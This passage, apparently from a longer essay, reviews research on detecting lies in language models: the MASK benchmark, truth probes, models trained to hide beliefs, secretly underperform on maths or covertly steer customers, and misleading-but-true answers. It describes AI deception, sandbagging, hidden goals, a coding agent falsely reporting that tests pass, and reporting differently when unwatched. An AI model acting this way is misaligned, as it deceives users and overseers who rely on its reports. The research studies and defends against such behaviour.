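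Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's pressured replies with a question meant to take it out of its role. In 83.6% of cases, its account of whether it had lied matched the MASK benchmark's classification. This is good evidence that most of the false replies weren't mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they weren't performances, because an actor who has played a liar will also agree afterwards that the lines were false.

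A different problem arises when a prompt changes what the model quasi-believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini "You are Qwen" (a rival model), they found it very hard to get Gemini to say anything else about its identity without strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's training. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. When Gemini was playing one of MASK's characters, "You can stop roleplaying now" was almost always enough to get it to drop the role.

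Gemini more plausibly accepted the statement that it was Qwen than lied about it, since a model has little to go on about its own identity besides its training and its prompt. In that case it was sincerely wrong, even though comparing its answers with and without the prompt would suggest that it was lying. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but a bare statement can evidently change a model's beliefs too.

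Asking the model to drop the act is a sensible first test, but a determined liar would not drop it either. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model may not work in a conversation where it is keeping up a lie. Researchers then have to rely on what it says in other conversations, where its quasi-beliefs may be different.

### When a probe disagrees with the answer

A truth probe seems to offer a way out. If the model says one thing and the probe indicates the opposite, it is tempting to conclude that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this inference on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. When they asked one model whether Sting is a police officer, it gave "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe put the chance that this answer was wrong at 90%. (Sting is a singer, whose band was called The Police.)

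They sorted such disagreements into three kinds:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer confidently, and the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the model and the probe are each better on different questions.
- "Deception": both are confident, the probe is right and the model is wrong.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three sets of questions. They were more common on the third, but so were cases in which the probe was confidently wrong. The probes did better overall largely because their confidence matched how often they were right.

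One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models knew the answers and were hiding them. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5% of the time. If GPT-J's answers had only been distorted versions of what the probe read, combining the two would have helped little, so GPT-J's answers must have contained some information that the probe missed.

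Neither model was a trained chat assistant, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots lie. But Liu and colleagues' caution still applies. They say that even in the third kind of disagreement, a confident contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for believing one thing and choosing to say another, which is why they keep "deception" in quotation marks.

### Models whose beliefs researchers checked first

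To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they already know are lies. A common method is to train a model to say something false. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked at seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If they didn't, earlier tests that used them are hard to interpret, whether the detector passed or failed.

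Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen. One kind secretly takes the user to be a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine *contente*. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information, although it writes in its private reasoning that it knows and should deny it. Another kind deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English and denies doing so.

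To check the beliefs, they discarded any reply in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they gave some of the models new tasks where the belief would matter. One version of Qwen with a secret about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of the new cases, and the other did so in 78%. On 94% of the new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. This is the sort of evidence needed under Thormann's definition of g-belief, because the same information helps with the translation and shapes the denial.

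They then tried several detectors on these models and on models that had simply been told to lie. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest statements, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model makes the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
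| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | The model's leanings on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the subject's private reasoning as well as its reply, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues warn that this detector had an advantage, because they had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors might still be useful alongside other checks.

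They also acknowledge a circularity, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore build verified test models only from lies they can already detect in some way, and the lies that most worry them may not be among these.

### Knowing falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the question of intent by targeting only "knowing falsehoods". A reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the reply, including the model's own reasoning. The statement may happen to be true, like Ana's lie about the shop.

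They accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes a claim:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output that states it.
2. The model asserts it with high probability once researchers remove a pressure or incentive to deny it, changing as little else as possible.
3. The model has done well in training on text that it could predict only by taking the claim to be true.

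The first ground is the easiest to apply because anyone can check the transcript, but it assumes a competent model that takes in what it reads. The agent that opened the log and then wrote "All tests pass" out of habit would count as knowingly stating a falsehood, although nothing in its behaviour suggests that it had registered the nine failures.

The second ground is close to MASK's method, and it requires first deciding whether the removed words were pressure or information. "You are Qwen" could be either. The third depends on a model's history, as g-belief does, and on a judgement about what training required. Slocum and colleagues' model used a false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when checking a text, which suggests that training can instil a claim for some purposes and not others.

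Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled mostly on the first ground, and trained more elaborate probes on them. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. A truthful denial of a goal and a lie about it can use the same words, so a reader can't tell them apart from the replies alone. On five of the eight models, a probe ranked a random lie above a random honest denial between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. The best older probe scored about 75% on this measure on Cooney and colleagues' test models.

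This is a large improvement, and it shows that the June results were due at least as much to weak detectors as to missing beliefs. But a simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. The median score was 91.3%, against 90.8% for one of the best probes. So these probabilities were about as useful for detecting lies as the model's activations, even though the model replied with a denial.

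The maths model was the exception, at 63%. The score rose to 93% when the conversation already included an example of the model deliberately underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that, without such an example, the model may not believe it has this hidden goal when someone asks about it. That would fit Cooney and colleagues' finding that the model reasons about underperforming while it does maths. A researcher who explained every miss this way could never discover that a probe had failed, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also looked for independent support from a separate tool that describes activations in words.

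Their eighth model steers enterprise customers towards renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free-tier customers. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier character "believes" it has no such goal. If we ascribe quasi-beliefs to each conversation, the free-tier denial is honest. However, an auditor who tested only the free tier would still get a false picture of the product.

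### Misleading with the truth

Detecting every false statement wouldn't catch every deception. In *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had accounts in Swiss banks. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his answer implied that he hadn't.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether models can do this too. He gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth to choose from. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. After seeing two examples and an instruction to deceive without lying, Gemma chose the misleading option 74 times and Llama 67 times. The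 third model, Mistral, chose the honest answer 46 times, more often than either of the other two.

He then ran truth probes on all the answers. The probe for Llama flagged 83.5% of the lies, 53.6% of the misleading truths and 22.7% of the honest answers. When he trained it on statements that appeared as replies to questions, it flagged the same share of the lies, 74.2% of the misleading truths and 7.2% of the honest answers.

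These figures are hard to interpret. Misleading truths are still true, so a perfect truth probe wouldn't flag any of them, and these probes must have been responding to something besides truth. Berger thinks the second kind of probe may pick up signs of deceptiveness, though it might only be responding to how strange a sentence about predators is as a reply to a question about hippos. He also fed the models prepared answers at this stage, so they weren't deceiving anyone when probed.

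Berger argues against Smith and colleagues' claim that detecting knowing falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. Bronston is a clear counterexample if a detector checks only what someone volunteers. But Smith and colleagues also imagine asking follow-up questions and checking the answers. Asking Bronston "Did you have a personal account?" would have forced him to lie, admit that he did or refuse to answer. Berger proposes looking for what a model represents its listener as believing, and flagging replies that the model represents as creating a false belief.

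### Better definitions or better evidence?

A better definition could settle some of these problems. Bronston didn't lie, so whether a detector should flag him depends on whether people want it to find quasi-lies or strategic deception in Thormann's sense, which they should decide before training it. MASK's reward for models without beliefs is also a matter of definition, and researchers can remove it by counting lies only among cases where the model has a belief. Cooney and colleagues deal with models like the Bird Labs one by requiring that a liar know the truth in the same context where it lies.

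Whether role-play can be a quasi-lie depends partly on the definition. If a quasi-lie requires a quasi-assertion, a line in a play doesn't count. But we still need evidence to determine whether Gemini took the White House scenario for a play, whether it had accepted that it was Qwen, and whether a trained denial is a reflex.

The most useful evidence would probably come from agents, as Smith and colleagues suggest. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be unclear which of its two statements shows what it thinks, but an agent can also act. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines by the door and then, once outside, plays instead of relieving itself. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly no longer fooled, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Researchers could similarly vary whether the programmer reads logs. If the coding agent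 reported the nine failures to programmers who would check and hid them from those who wouldn't, neither a misreading nor a stock phrase would explain the pattern.

Evidence of this kind also makes the circle that Cooney and colleagues describe less troubling for quasi-lies than for lies. If nothing the agent did in any circumstances would suggest that it had registered the nine failures, it didn't quasi-believe that they had happened, so its message wasn't a quasi-lie. A representationalist could still say that it had lied. For everyone else, the difficulty is practical, because researchers can test only a few of the circumstances in which the agent might show that it had registered the failures.
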